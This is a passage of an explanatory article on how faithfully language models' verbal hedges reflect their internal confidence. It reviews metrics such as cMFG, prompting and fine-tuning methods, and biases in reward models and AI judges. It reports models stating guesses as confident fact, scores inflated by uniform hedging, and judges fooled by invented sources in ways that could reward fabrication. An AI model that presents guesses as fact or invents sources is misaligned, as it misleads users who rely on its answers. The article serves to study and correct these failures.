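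The ranges also differed between languages. Italian and Hindi speakers tended to assign more confidence than the others to the weakest expressions, and Japanese speakers assigned less to the strongest. GPT-5 mini wrote the answers separately in each language, so some of the difference may come from the phrases it chose. Still, a judge that has learned English norms could easily read more confidence into a firm Japanese answer than Japanese speakers would.

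### Why a score of 0.5 is the baseline

The average of F over a set of questions depends heavily on how easy the questions are. If a model never hedges, its average F equals its average confidence, so it could score nearly 1 on an easy quiz, where it has no need to hedge.

Yona and colleagues therefore introduced conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort the answers into ten bands by confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), average F within each band, and then average the ten results so that each band counts equally. A model that never hedges scores about 0.05 in the lowest band, 0.15 in the next and 0.95 in the highest, for an average of 0.5. Wording that perfectly matches the model's confidence scores 1, and wording that expresses the exact opposite can score less than 0.5.

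*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes 0.5 as the score of a model whose decisiveness is independent of its confidence. That is true of a model that never hedges, but other kinds of unrelated wording score higher. If a model gives every answer the same decisiveness *d*, and its confidence covers the whole scale,

cMFG = 0.5 + *d*(1 − *d*).

| Wording of every answer | Decisiveness | cMFG |
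| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain statement | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| "Very likely" | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| "Likely" | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| A hedge that sounds like even odds | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Picking decisiveness at random from the whole scale gives a score of about 0.67. A model could reach 0.75 by putting the same "possibly" in front of everything, which wouldn't help users decide which answers to check. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* that measures of this kind don't penalise repeated hedges. A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 may mean that the model's hedges have begun to follow its confidence, or only that it hedges more. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence would help distinguish these two cases.

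Another difficulty arises when a model's confidence covers only a narrow range, as it often does in models that reason before they answer. A confidence band with three answers then counts as much as one with three hundred. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* proposes a revised metric, cMFG*, which weights each band by its width and ignores parts of the scale that the model never uses.

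### What models do when asked to hedge

With an ordinary prompt, chat models score close to 0.5 because they hardly hedge. Yona and colleagues tested two GPT and three Gemini models this way on two sets of factual questions. None of the models expressed any doubt, although their answers often conflicted when a question was repeated. Their scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. The quality of the judge barely affects this result, since there were no hedges to rate.

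The researchers then told the models to hedge any answer they were uncertain about. Most scores stayed below 0.6. Gemini Ultra had the best score, 0.70, on questions about obscure people and works, but it dropped to 0.53 when the researchers added four example answers to the instruction. Even in two of the best cases, decisiveness and confidence were only weakly correlated. The models hedged some high-confidence answers and stated some low-confidence ones plainly. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from hedging more often rather than from hedging the right answers.

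*MetaFaith* repeated the exercise with 16 models and 10 sets of questions, on subjects from maths to common sense. Without a request to hedge, the models' average scores were between 0.36 and 0.54. With the best of the simple prompts for each set of questions, they were between 0.50 and 0.62. The wording of the request made little difference. For 14 of the 16 models, average decisiveness had no statistically significant correlation with average confidence across the test settings.

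More elaborate prompts didn't help much either. Liu and colleagues tried twelve strategies on five models, including personas, promised rewards, step-by-step instructions and permission to use filler words. The best added at most 0.08 to a model's average.

Prompts designed for factual calibration could lower scores substantially. One method, which has the model state relevant facts and reflect on them before it expresses confidence, cut GPT-4o mini's score on the obscure questions from 0.57 to 0.21.

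These models were from 2024 and early 2025, but newer ones aren't much better. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust*, from May 2026, puts the typical cMFG of current models at 0.5 to 0.7.

### MetaFaith

The method that gives *MetaFaith* its name worked better. It borrows the psychological idea of metacognition, a person's awareness of their own thinking. A strong model, either GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writes an instruction for the model under test. The most successful version describes the model as good at sensing how sure it is and gives examples of hedges. The researchers put this in the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message. The two writer models produced 20 versions, and the wording again mattered little.

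MetaFaith raised the average score across all the question sets by up to 0.30 compared with no request to hedge, and by up to 0.24 compared with a simple request. Accuracy stayed about the same. People who compared the replies preferred MetaFaith's to those from the simple request 83% of the time.

The researchers tested what the talk of self-awareness contributed by removing it and keeping the examples of hedges. The table gives cMFG on the obscure questions, with instructions that GPT-4o wrote.

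| Model | Simple request to hedge | With examples of hedges | With self-awareness as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the self-awareness is crucial. It helped all four models, but for three of them the example hedges account for at least two-thirds of the gain. A model that hedged everything equally could also reach all the scores in the last column. People preferred MetaFaith's replies, which is some evidence that its hedges are better than that, though they may just have liked a more careful tone. The method is worth having as an easy fix that needs no training, but we can't tell from these scores alone whether the hedges fall on the right answers.

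Fine-tuning a model on suitably hedged answers has produced somewhat higher scores, up to 0.80 for Eikema and colleagues.

### Whether models have their own meanings for hedges

By the standard used so far, a model fails if human readers take its "perhaps" to mean more or less confidence than the model has. Liu and Cohan tested a weaker requirement, that the model use each phrase at about the same level of confidence every time, even if people would read the phrase differently.

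They measured this with marker internal confidence. For a given model, task and phrase,

marker internal confidence = total internal confidence in the sentences that contain the phrase ÷ number of those sentences.

If a model writes "I think" in three sentences, with confidence of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the phrase's value is the average, 0.7. Liu and Cohan calculated these values for 13 models on 11 datasets. They told each model to use at most one such phrase per sentence when it was uncertain, and they also calculated a value for sentences without a hedge.

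A test of how stable the values were compared a phrase's value from one set of questions with the model's confidence in each new sentence that used the phrase. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 when the new questions came from the same dataset and 0.26 when they came from a different one. For the 13 models, the errors ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 within a dataset and from 0.12 to 0.29 across datasets. A user who had learned how confident GPT-5 is when it uses "probably" in a science quiz would be a poor judge of its confidence when it uses the word in another subject.

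Some of this shift is to be expected. For several models, a phrase's value tended to be higher on datasets where the model was more accurate. If a model is nearly always confident on an easy quiz, even the answers it hedges will tend to have high confidence.

A small error doesn't prove that a model's hedges are meaningful. If a model's confidence were always 0.9, every phrase would have the value 0.9 and the error would be zero, but the choice of phrase would carry no information. The models' confidence usually covered most of the scale, yet the average values of their phrases were close together, so the phrases can't have separated surer answers from doubtful ones very well.

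Models did seem better at keeping their phrases in the same order across datasets. If "probably" had a higher value than "perhaps" on one dataset, it tended to on the others too. But much of this agreement came from the unhedged sentences. The table gives the average rank correlation between datasets, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Model | With unhedged sentences | Without them |
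| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

Apart from the small Qwen3-1.7B, these models were consistent mainly in whether they hedged, and their choice of hedge meant much less. A user would do better to treat "I think", "probably" and "perhaps" from such a model as the same signal than as different levels of confidence.

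Liu and Cohan also ran four models with a metacognitive prompt like MetaFaith's. In all four, the values of the different phrases moved closer together. For Llama 3.1 8B, their spread relative to their average fell from 0.29 to 0.13. One would expect this if the prompt mostly makes models hedge more, without making them choose their hedges more carefully.

### How often each phrase goes with a right answer

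Users can't see a model's internal confidence, and most of them care more about whether the answer is right. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, gave each phrase a value based on accuracy instead:

marker accuracy = right answers that contain the phrase ÷ all answers that contain it.

The two measures can differ. The model that learned its geography from a faulty almanac would have an internal confidence of 1.0 whenever it said "I'm certain", but a marker accuracy of only 0.6.

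Across seven models and seven datasets, the pattern was much the same as for internal confidence. When the researchers used a phrase's measured accuracy to predict its accuracy on new questions, the average calibration error was 8% within the same dataset and 18% on a different one. Asking the models for a percentage gave an error of 17%. A model's phrases are therefore a better guide than its stated percentages once someone has measured them on a particular kind of question, but the advantage disappears when the subject changes. The order of the phrases was even less stable than in Liu and Cohan's study, with an average rank correlation of 0.21. More accurate models tended to be more consistent.

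Phrases with an accuracy below 10% appeared in only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset. Liu, Zong and colleagues also count this as a failure, but most of the datasets were multiple choice or yes-or-no. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions is right half the time, so even a phrase that honestly signals a guess should not have an accuracy near zero on those questions.

The multilingual study by Terranova and colleagues suggests that these problems are worse outside English. On multiple-choice questions, models were better calibrated in English than in the other six languages, whether the researchers measured confidence from hedges, stated numbers, token probabilities or repeated answers. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, had better calibrated hedges and stated numbers than models without that training, but their token probabilities and repeated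 answers were less well calibrated. Training can thus improve the calibration of a model's words while worsening that of its internal confidence.

### Learning what a model's phrases are worth

Counting right answers is difficult when a reply contains several hedges or a phrase is rare. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, handle both with a method called VOCAL. It leaves the model alone and learns a value between 0 and 1 for each of its phrases. A reply's confidence *c* is the average value of the phrases in it, and *z* is 1 if the reply is right and 0 if it is wrong. VOCAL looks for the values that minimise

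average of [−*z* log *c* − (1 − *z*) log(1 − *c*)] + γ × sum of *W*ᵢⱼ(*c*ᵢ − *c*ⱼ)².

The first part is large when a wrong answer has high confidence or a right answer has low confidence. For a phrase that always appears alone, it is smallest when the phrase's value equals its marker accuracy. The second part covers pairs of phrases, where *W*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of phrases *i* and *j*, and γ is a small constant. It gives similar phrases similar values unless the data strongly support different ones, so data on common phrases can help estimate the value of a rare one. However, VOCAL by default measures similarity by overlapping fragments of text, so it can treat "likely" and "unlikely" as similar.

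Duan and colleagues compared the values for GPT-4o on science questions with values from studies of human readers.

| Phrase | GPT-4o | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Absolutely certain" | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| "Sure" | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| "I think" | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| "Almost certain" | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| "Very likely" | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| "Likely" | 0.00 | 0.66 |

On these figures, GPT-4o's "I think" is a better sign that its answer is correct than its "very likely", and its "likely" has a value of zero. The order is more believable than the numbers. A value of zero would mean that GPT-4o was essentially never right when it wrote "likely", even though it answers most of the questions correctly. Every GPT-4o value in the unrounded table is also a multiple of 1/31 (0.355 is 11/31, for example, and 0.710 is 22/31). That would be a strange coincidence if the values were learned probabilities, but it is the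 pattern that ranks of 32 phrases, scaled from 0 to 1, would produce. If the values are ranks, it makes little sense to compare them directly with human percentages.

The prompt may also have influenced the choice of phrases. It included a list of expressions and an instruction to use some in the answer, so GPT-4o had to use a marker even when it was fully confident. A "likely" added to meet this requirement is a weaker signal than one the model uses without such an instruction.

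The learned values helped predict which answers were right, whatever they represent. With the human values, GPT-4o's phrases separated right from wrong answers on school maths problems with an AUROC of 0.41, worse than chance. Learned values raised this to around 0.6. In six comparisons across three models, VOCAL's AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.72, and in five of them it beat two measures based on the token probabilities of a single answer. Values learned from one model's answers also worked fairly well on other models, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.72 on science questions. Models' phrases therefore carry some information about correctness, some of it shared across models, but readers who rely on the ordinary human meanings will miss part of it.

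### Choosing a word for a known probability

One possible reason for this is that models don't know which word fits which level of confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested this by giving nine models 100 probability estimates at a time, as if from a system that predicts floods or cancer. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was.

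The researchers scored the choices from 0 to 1 by whether stronger phrases went with higher numbers, with a penalty for unused phrases. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood. It always chose the same phrases for the same estimates, and its choices were close to the ranges experts assign to the phrases, with an average error of 0.08. Most of the other models were much worse, and all nine tended to overstate how likely events were.

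No model scored above 0.40 for the certainty of the prediction, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models kept to middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", whatever the numbers were. Giving them the summary statistics directly didn't help, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues attributed the problem to putting the numbers into words.

However, the certainty task was strange. A model lost marks if it never used the phrase "completely uncertain", but even in the least certain cases the estimates had a standard deviation of at most about 7 percentage points, which few people would describe that way. When the researchers scored the same answers by the variance of the estimates, GPT-5.4's result rose to 0.57.

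The likelihood result is more relevant to hedging, since "It's likely Elmo" also turns a probability into a word. Small models may well not know which words fit which probabilities. GPT-5.4 evidently does, at least when it is given the probabilities and a list of phrases. When a model that strong hedges its own answers badly, it is more likely that it doesn't use its internal confidence to choose its words, or that its training did little to reward this.

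## Why standard training favours confident wording

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that, in tests, chat models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Their wording separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56). Models strongly asserted just 2.1% of their wrong answers. Most wrong answers were plain statements, which readers take as confident, and several stages of training push models towards this wording.

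### Before and after training on human preferences

Pretraining teaches a model both hedges and strengtheners, and its scoring rule discourages misplaced confidence in the token probabilities. If a model assigned 90% probability to continuations that occur 70% of the time, it could improve its score by lowering that probability. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a version of this argument. It also reproduces OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

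Good calibration doesn't prevent errors. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Such a model should therefore hedge many of its answers.

To find where in training the wording changes, Zhou and colleagues compared three GPT-3 models: one with pretraining only, one with fine-tuning on examples, and one with reinforcement learning from human preferences. The first two produced more hedges than strengtheners, and the third produced more strengtheners than hedges. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its pretrained and chat versions, but the chat versions had both kinds of extra training, so only the GPT-3 comparison points to reinforcement learning in particular.

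### What annotators choose

To collect human preferences, developers show annotators two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. Zhou and colleagues counted the phrases expressing certainty or uncertainty in four public datasets of these choices.

| Marker | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hedges | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Strengtheners | 2.72% | 2.95% |

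Expressions of certainty and uncertainty were both more common in the rejected texts. In direct comparisons, annotators chose texts that expressed uncertainty 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts that expressed certainty. Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty. But annotators also chose plain texts 9% more often than texts that expressed certainty, so they seem to have disliked both kinds of expression.

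These differences are small and may not be due to the wording. Writers hedge more when they know less, so the hedged texts may have been worse. One of the four datasets appears from its name to be synthetic, so some of the choices may not have come from people.

There is better evidence that confident wording hides mistakes. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Hosking and colleagues in which raters were less likely to notice factual errors in more assertive text. This held even when the researchers manipulated the assertiveness themselves, which rules out other differences between the texts as the explanation. A confident wrong answer could therefore win a comparison even if the annotator doesn't dislike hedges.

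### How reward models treat hedges

Annotators can't judge every reply that a model writes during training, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each reply a score *R*, and its training minimises

−log σ(*R*(chosen) − *R*(rejected)), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ˣ).

The σ term is the reward model's estimate of the chance that an annotator would choose the first reply. Equal scores give 50%.

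Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model trained on the datasets above. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86. The formula converts the 5.89 gap between plain openings and hedges into a 99.7% chance that an annotator would choose the plain one. The annotators' real preference was much weaker, so the reward model seems to have greatly exaggerated it. However, replies that stop before the answer are unusual, and the scores for complete answers might be closer together.

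In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to replies from a standard test set for reward models. The reward models consistently scored the same reply higher with a confidence of 7 to 10 than with one of 0 to 3, whether the reply was good or bad.

The problem persists in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four models near the top of a public leaderboard and the older one that Zhou and colleagues had used. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers and "The answer is" in front of others. When the right answer had the hedge and the wrong one did not, the models' accuracy at picking the right one fell by 22.6% on average. This is stronger evidence than the counts from the preference data, because only the wording changed.

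A reward model should still score a plain right answer above a hedged one, since the hedge adds nothing useful. Fein and colleagues propose this order, from best to worst:

1. a plain right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. a hedged wrong answer
4. a plain wrong answer.

All five reward models tended to score a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one, so training with them would reward a chat model for dropping the hedge. Fein and colleagues did not train any chat models to see how much of this bias they pick up. Leng and colleagues compared existing models before and after preference training, and found that the models' stated confidence was bunched near the top of the scale afterwards.

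### Correcting the reward

Leng and colleagues propose two corrections. The first retrains the reward model on copies of each reply with high and low confidence attached, so that it learns to score high confidence above low for chosen replies and below it for rejected ones. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward instead:

reward = *r* + 2(*r* − average)(*s* − 0.5),

where *r* is the score of the reply with its confidence statement removed, "average" is a running average of such scores, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If a reply scores one point above average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to its reward. If it scores one point below, the same statement costs 0.8.

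The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on common-sense questions, answered without written reasoning.

| Training | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.21 | 0.59 | 71.8% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 0.17 | 0.58 | 76.4% |
| Retrained reward model | 0.12 | 0.56 | 77.1% |
| Adjusted reward | 0.05 | 0.58 | 77.0% |

Both corrections reduced the calibration error without hurting accuracy, but the AUROC barely changed. The model's confidence came closer to its overall accuracy, but was hardly better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

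The results for standard reinforcement learning are also less negative than Leng and colleagues suggest. The training reduced calibration error on four of the six question sets that Llama answered in this way, and accuracy rose on those same four. AUROC fell on five of the six, so the training mainly harmed the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

A third version improved that ability more. It builds the correction into direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the chat model on annotators' choices without a separate reward model. On maths problems that Mistral 7B worked through step by step, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.19 and the AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.72.

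A weakness of the adjusted reward is that it favours a stated confidence of 100% or 0%. The adjustment is linear in *s*, so a model does best by stating 100% if it expects an above-average score and 0% if it expects a below-average one. It never gains by stating 70%, though other scoring rules do reward honest intermediate values. The adjustment also depends on whether the reward model scored the answer above average, not on whether the answer is true.

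Fein and colleagues instead remove the bias from inside the reward model. They find the direction in its activations that separates hedged answers from plain ones, then subtract the part of each activation that lies along it. This reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models. The models still scored plain wording above hedged wording on questions where they had ranked the plain answers correctly, but they now scored hedged wording higher on questions where they had ranked them incorrectly. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

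*Reward Bias Substitution* mainly warns that fixing one bias can make another worse. For example, it notes that models may write longer replies when unsure, partly because they hedge more. A developer who penalises length to stop rambling might therefore also penalise hedging.

### AI judges

Developers also use chat models as judges, both to compare systems and to supply rewards. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether hedges and strengtheners affect their verdicts. The researchers took 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and a Bing chatbot had given to factual questions. They had GPT-4o add common hedges or strengtheners without changing the content, and people checked the edits. Each judge then saw the question, the answer and a reference answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. Since the judge could compare the answer with the reference, the added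 wording should not have affected its verdict.

The table shows how often each judge accepted GPT-4's right answers.

| Judge | Plain | With a strengthener | With a hedge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Hedges lowered GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge by 19 points, although the drop was only 6.6 points on the Bing chatbot's answers. GPT-4 Turbo was hardly affected. Most judges assessed wrong answers more accurately when the answers were hedged, but only because hedging made the judges more likely to reject any answer.

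Nine people did the same task on 100 answers, three for each kind of wording. They were 87.3% accurate on plain and strengthened answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. This doesn't contradict the preference data, because choosing the better of two replies is a different task. People checking an answer against a reference know the right answer, so they can ignore a hedge.

The researchers also had Llama 3 70B compare replies from a stronger and a weaker GPT model. It chose the stronger model's replies 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time when hedges were added to them. The same judge had been among the steadiest at marking answers right or wrong. Some penalty is reasonable, since a needless "I'm not sure" makes a reply worse and no well-calibrated model would hedge everything, but this penalty was large enough that a developer relying on the judge would have picked the weaker model.

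Newer judges do better, at least on questions with clear answers. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three of them 500 pairs in which the wrong answer sounded certain and the right one was hedged. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. The study didn't compare these results with results for unaltered answers, so some of the errors may have had nothing to do with wording. Warning the judges about confident phrasing raised the two lower scores to about 96%, which suggests that wording caused some of the errors. The questions came from a public benchmark published in 2022, so the judges may already have known the answers, and they may depend more on wording when they don't.

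Invented sources fooled the same judges far more often. When the wrong answer cited a made-up study or institution, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer 78.8% of the time, and Gemma did so 51.0% of the time, about the same as guessing. Training a model with such judges could reward it for inventing sources.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns 0. Guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

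Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 out of 100 questions. The first says "I don't know" to the other 30, and the second guesses confidently, with a 30% chance of being right each time. The first scores 70 and the second scores about 79, even though it gives about 21 wrong answers. A developer who picks the model with the higher score will pick the one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine marked answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable reply containing false claims.

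### A penalty for wrong answers

Their remedy is to tell the model how confident it needs to be, and to set a penalty to match. For a threshold *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its average score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*).

The expected score for answering is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. Adding *pt* to both sides gives *p* > *t*, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence, *p*, exceeds the threshold, *t*.

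| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score of a guess with *p* = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | +0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 |

The first row is ordinary right-or-wrong marking. With a threshold of 0.5, the model that guesses when unsure scores 79 − 21 = 58, while the model that answers "I don't know" when unsure still scores 70. The paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.

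The rule would also give models a reason to say "I don't know" instead of giving the answers they currently hedge. In *Wrong with Confidence*, hedged answers were right 36.0% of the time and unhedged ones 59.8%. Under right-or-wrong marking, a hedged answer scores 0.36 points more on average than "I don't know". With a threshold of 0.5, it scores 0.28 points less, while an unhedged answer still scores about 0.20 more.

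However, rewarding abstention doesn't by itself separate "I think" from "I know". With a threshold of 0.75, a model should answer whether it is 76% or 99% sure, and it gets the same score however it words the answer. Asking the same question at several thresholds would reveal more about how sure the model is. An answer it still gives at 0.9 might be worded as "I know", and one it gives at 0.5 but withholds at 0.75 might be worded as "I think". A developer would still have to train the model to use those words in ordinary conversations, where nobody states a threshold.

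Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the categories right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete, because models can also hedge, leave out details or ask a question. They argue that including "I don't know" is still better than having only right and wrong. They also warn that stating confidence as a number can sound absurd, such as being "1/365 certain" of somebody's birthday.

### Objections to the grading argument

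Kalai and colleagues argue that false answers are not inevitable in language models, because a program with a database of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never make an answer up. They also argue that web search won't remove the need to guess, because searches sometimes fail, and right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess when that happens.

Separate tests for false claims already exist, but Kalai and colleagues expect them to have little influence while most leaderboards reward guessing. They want penalties for wrong answers added to established tests, such as SWE-bench, which marks a model's repairs to software. Any particular confidence threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but stating it in the instructions makes the marking fair, as in exams that tell students how many marks they will lose for a wrong answer.

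A harder problem is that the argument proves that guessing maximises a test score, but not that developers' pursuit of test scores made their models overconfident. The GPT-4 charts don't settle this, because reinforcement learning can include human preferences as well as tests. A direct experiment would train the same model twice, with and without the penalty, and compare how often each version presents a guess as fact.

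The argument also explains guessing better than it explains confident wording. Under right-or-wrong marking, "I think it's Nouakchott" and "It's Nouakchott" should earn the same mark, so hedging shouldn't lower a model's score unless the grader penalises it. Some graders may do so, since language models help to mark four of the ten benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined.

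## Teaching hedges with example answers

If training has taught a model to drop its hedges, developers can try to restore them by fine-tuning it on hedged answers. Deciding which answers to hedge is difficult because human writers hedge what they are unsure of, and different things are hard for models. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that GPT-3 beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse at arithmetic. The hedges therefore have to match the model's own confidence, or its record of right and wrong answers.

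### The first trained hedges

In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) worked on BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot built for small talk. It got about 5% of trivia questions right, but human annotators judged 28% of its answers to be confident.

The researchers trained a second network, the calibrator, to estimate the chance that an answer was right. They also fine-tuned the chatbot to rewrite its answers with more or less confidence, depending on a control token in its input. The chatbot received the high-confidence token if the calibrator's estimate was above 0.375 and the low-confidence token otherwise. The original chatbot called a garron (a small horse) a type of lizard. The fine-tuned version replied, "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of lizard."

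The share of confident answers that were right rose from 13.7% to 38.9%. But only 72 of the 3,793 answers were now confident, down from 1,062, so the chatbot was hedging most of its right answers too. The calibrator worked almost as well when it saw only the question, which suggests it mostly recognised hard kinds of question.

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its own confidence in arithmetic answers, without a separate calibrator. Each training example contained a question, GPT-3's answer and a confidence label equal to GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. This label is crude. For example, "10 × 10 = 100" could get low confidence because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplication questions wrong.

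The researchers trained the model on about 10,000 examples of addition and subtraction, then tested it on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. Its Brier score was 0.22, better than the 0.34 it would have scored by giving the same confidence every time. On multiplication and division, it did no better than constant confidence.

In another version, the labels were five words from "lowest" to "highest". Replacing them with the names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom" worked very slightly better. A model can evidently learn when to use a label from the examples alone, whatever the label means in English. The developer is responsible for picking phrases that readers will interpret correctly.

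The position of the phrase can also matter. In 2023 experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-3 to add natural expressions of uncertainty, but it learned to calibrate them only to a limited extent. Its accuracy was 63% when the expression came before the answer and 80% otherwise.

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024) reported more success in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*. They chose the hedge for each training answer based on the model's own confidence in that answer. The finetuned model's hedges were well calibrated, particularly in answers with a single claim.

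### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

These methods all aim at factual calibration. Eikema and colleagues aim at faithful calibration instead, with a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. It requires a set of questions but no answer key:

1. Draw ten answers to each question from the model.
2. For each answer, calculate the share of the other nine that don't contradict it.
3. Look up the phrase for that share in a table based on human estimates.
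4. Have another language model work the phrase into the answer.
5. Fine-tune the original model on the rewritten answers.

This is the table of phrases:

| Confidence | Phrase |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.1 | Impossible |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | Almost impossible |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | Unlikely |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | Somewhat doubtful |
| 0.4 to 0.55 | Possible |
| 0.55 to 0.7 | Likely |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | Quite likely |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | Very likely |
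| 0.9 to 1 | Certain |

Suppose the question is again who pushed Big Bird, and the model's ten answers are Elmo six times, Grover three times and Oscar once.

| Answer | Other answers that agree | Confidence | Training example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elmo (6 times) | 5 of 9 | 0.56 | "It is likely that Elmo pushed Big Bird" |
| Grover (3 times) | 2 of 9 | 0.22 | "It is unlikely that Grover pushed Big Bird" |
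| Oscar (once) | 0 of 9 | 0 | "It is impossible that Oscar pushed Big Bird" |

Each answer is compared only with the other nine so that it doesn't count as evidence for itself. The method keeps the minority answers because it is meant to change the model's wording without changing its beliefs. A model that blamed Elmo 60% of the time should still do so after training. However, the researchers balanced the training data across confidence levels, which may change these proportions a little.

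The study used 5,654 questions from PopQA, a dataset about mostly obscure people and works. Generating the data took 15 hours, and fine-tuning each model took about 2.5 hours on a single high-end graphics processor.

### How well the tuned hedges match

The table gives the models' cMFG scores, which measure how well their wording matches their internal confidence, on PopQA questions held back from training. For the last column, the training answers ended with a fixed sentence such as "It is likely" instead of having a phrase worked into the answer.

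| Model | Ordinary prompt | Request to hedge | Tuned, phrase worked in | Tuned, phrase at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

OLMo 2 13B also scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of trivia questions, so the skill wasn't confined to PopQA.

The tuned OLMo 2 13B scored 0.78. Randomly shuffling its phrases among its answers would have lowered the score to about 0.63, so its choice of phrase does follow its confidence. A model can score up to 0.75 by hedging every answer equally, but this one used all nine phrases. Where tuning made the wording less faithful, the model had often needlessly hedged an answer it gave consistently.

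Accuracy fell by about 0.5 to 3.6 points compared with the ordinary prompt. Asking the untuned model to hedge had raised its accuracy, so the drop from that baseline was larger, up to 6.9 points.

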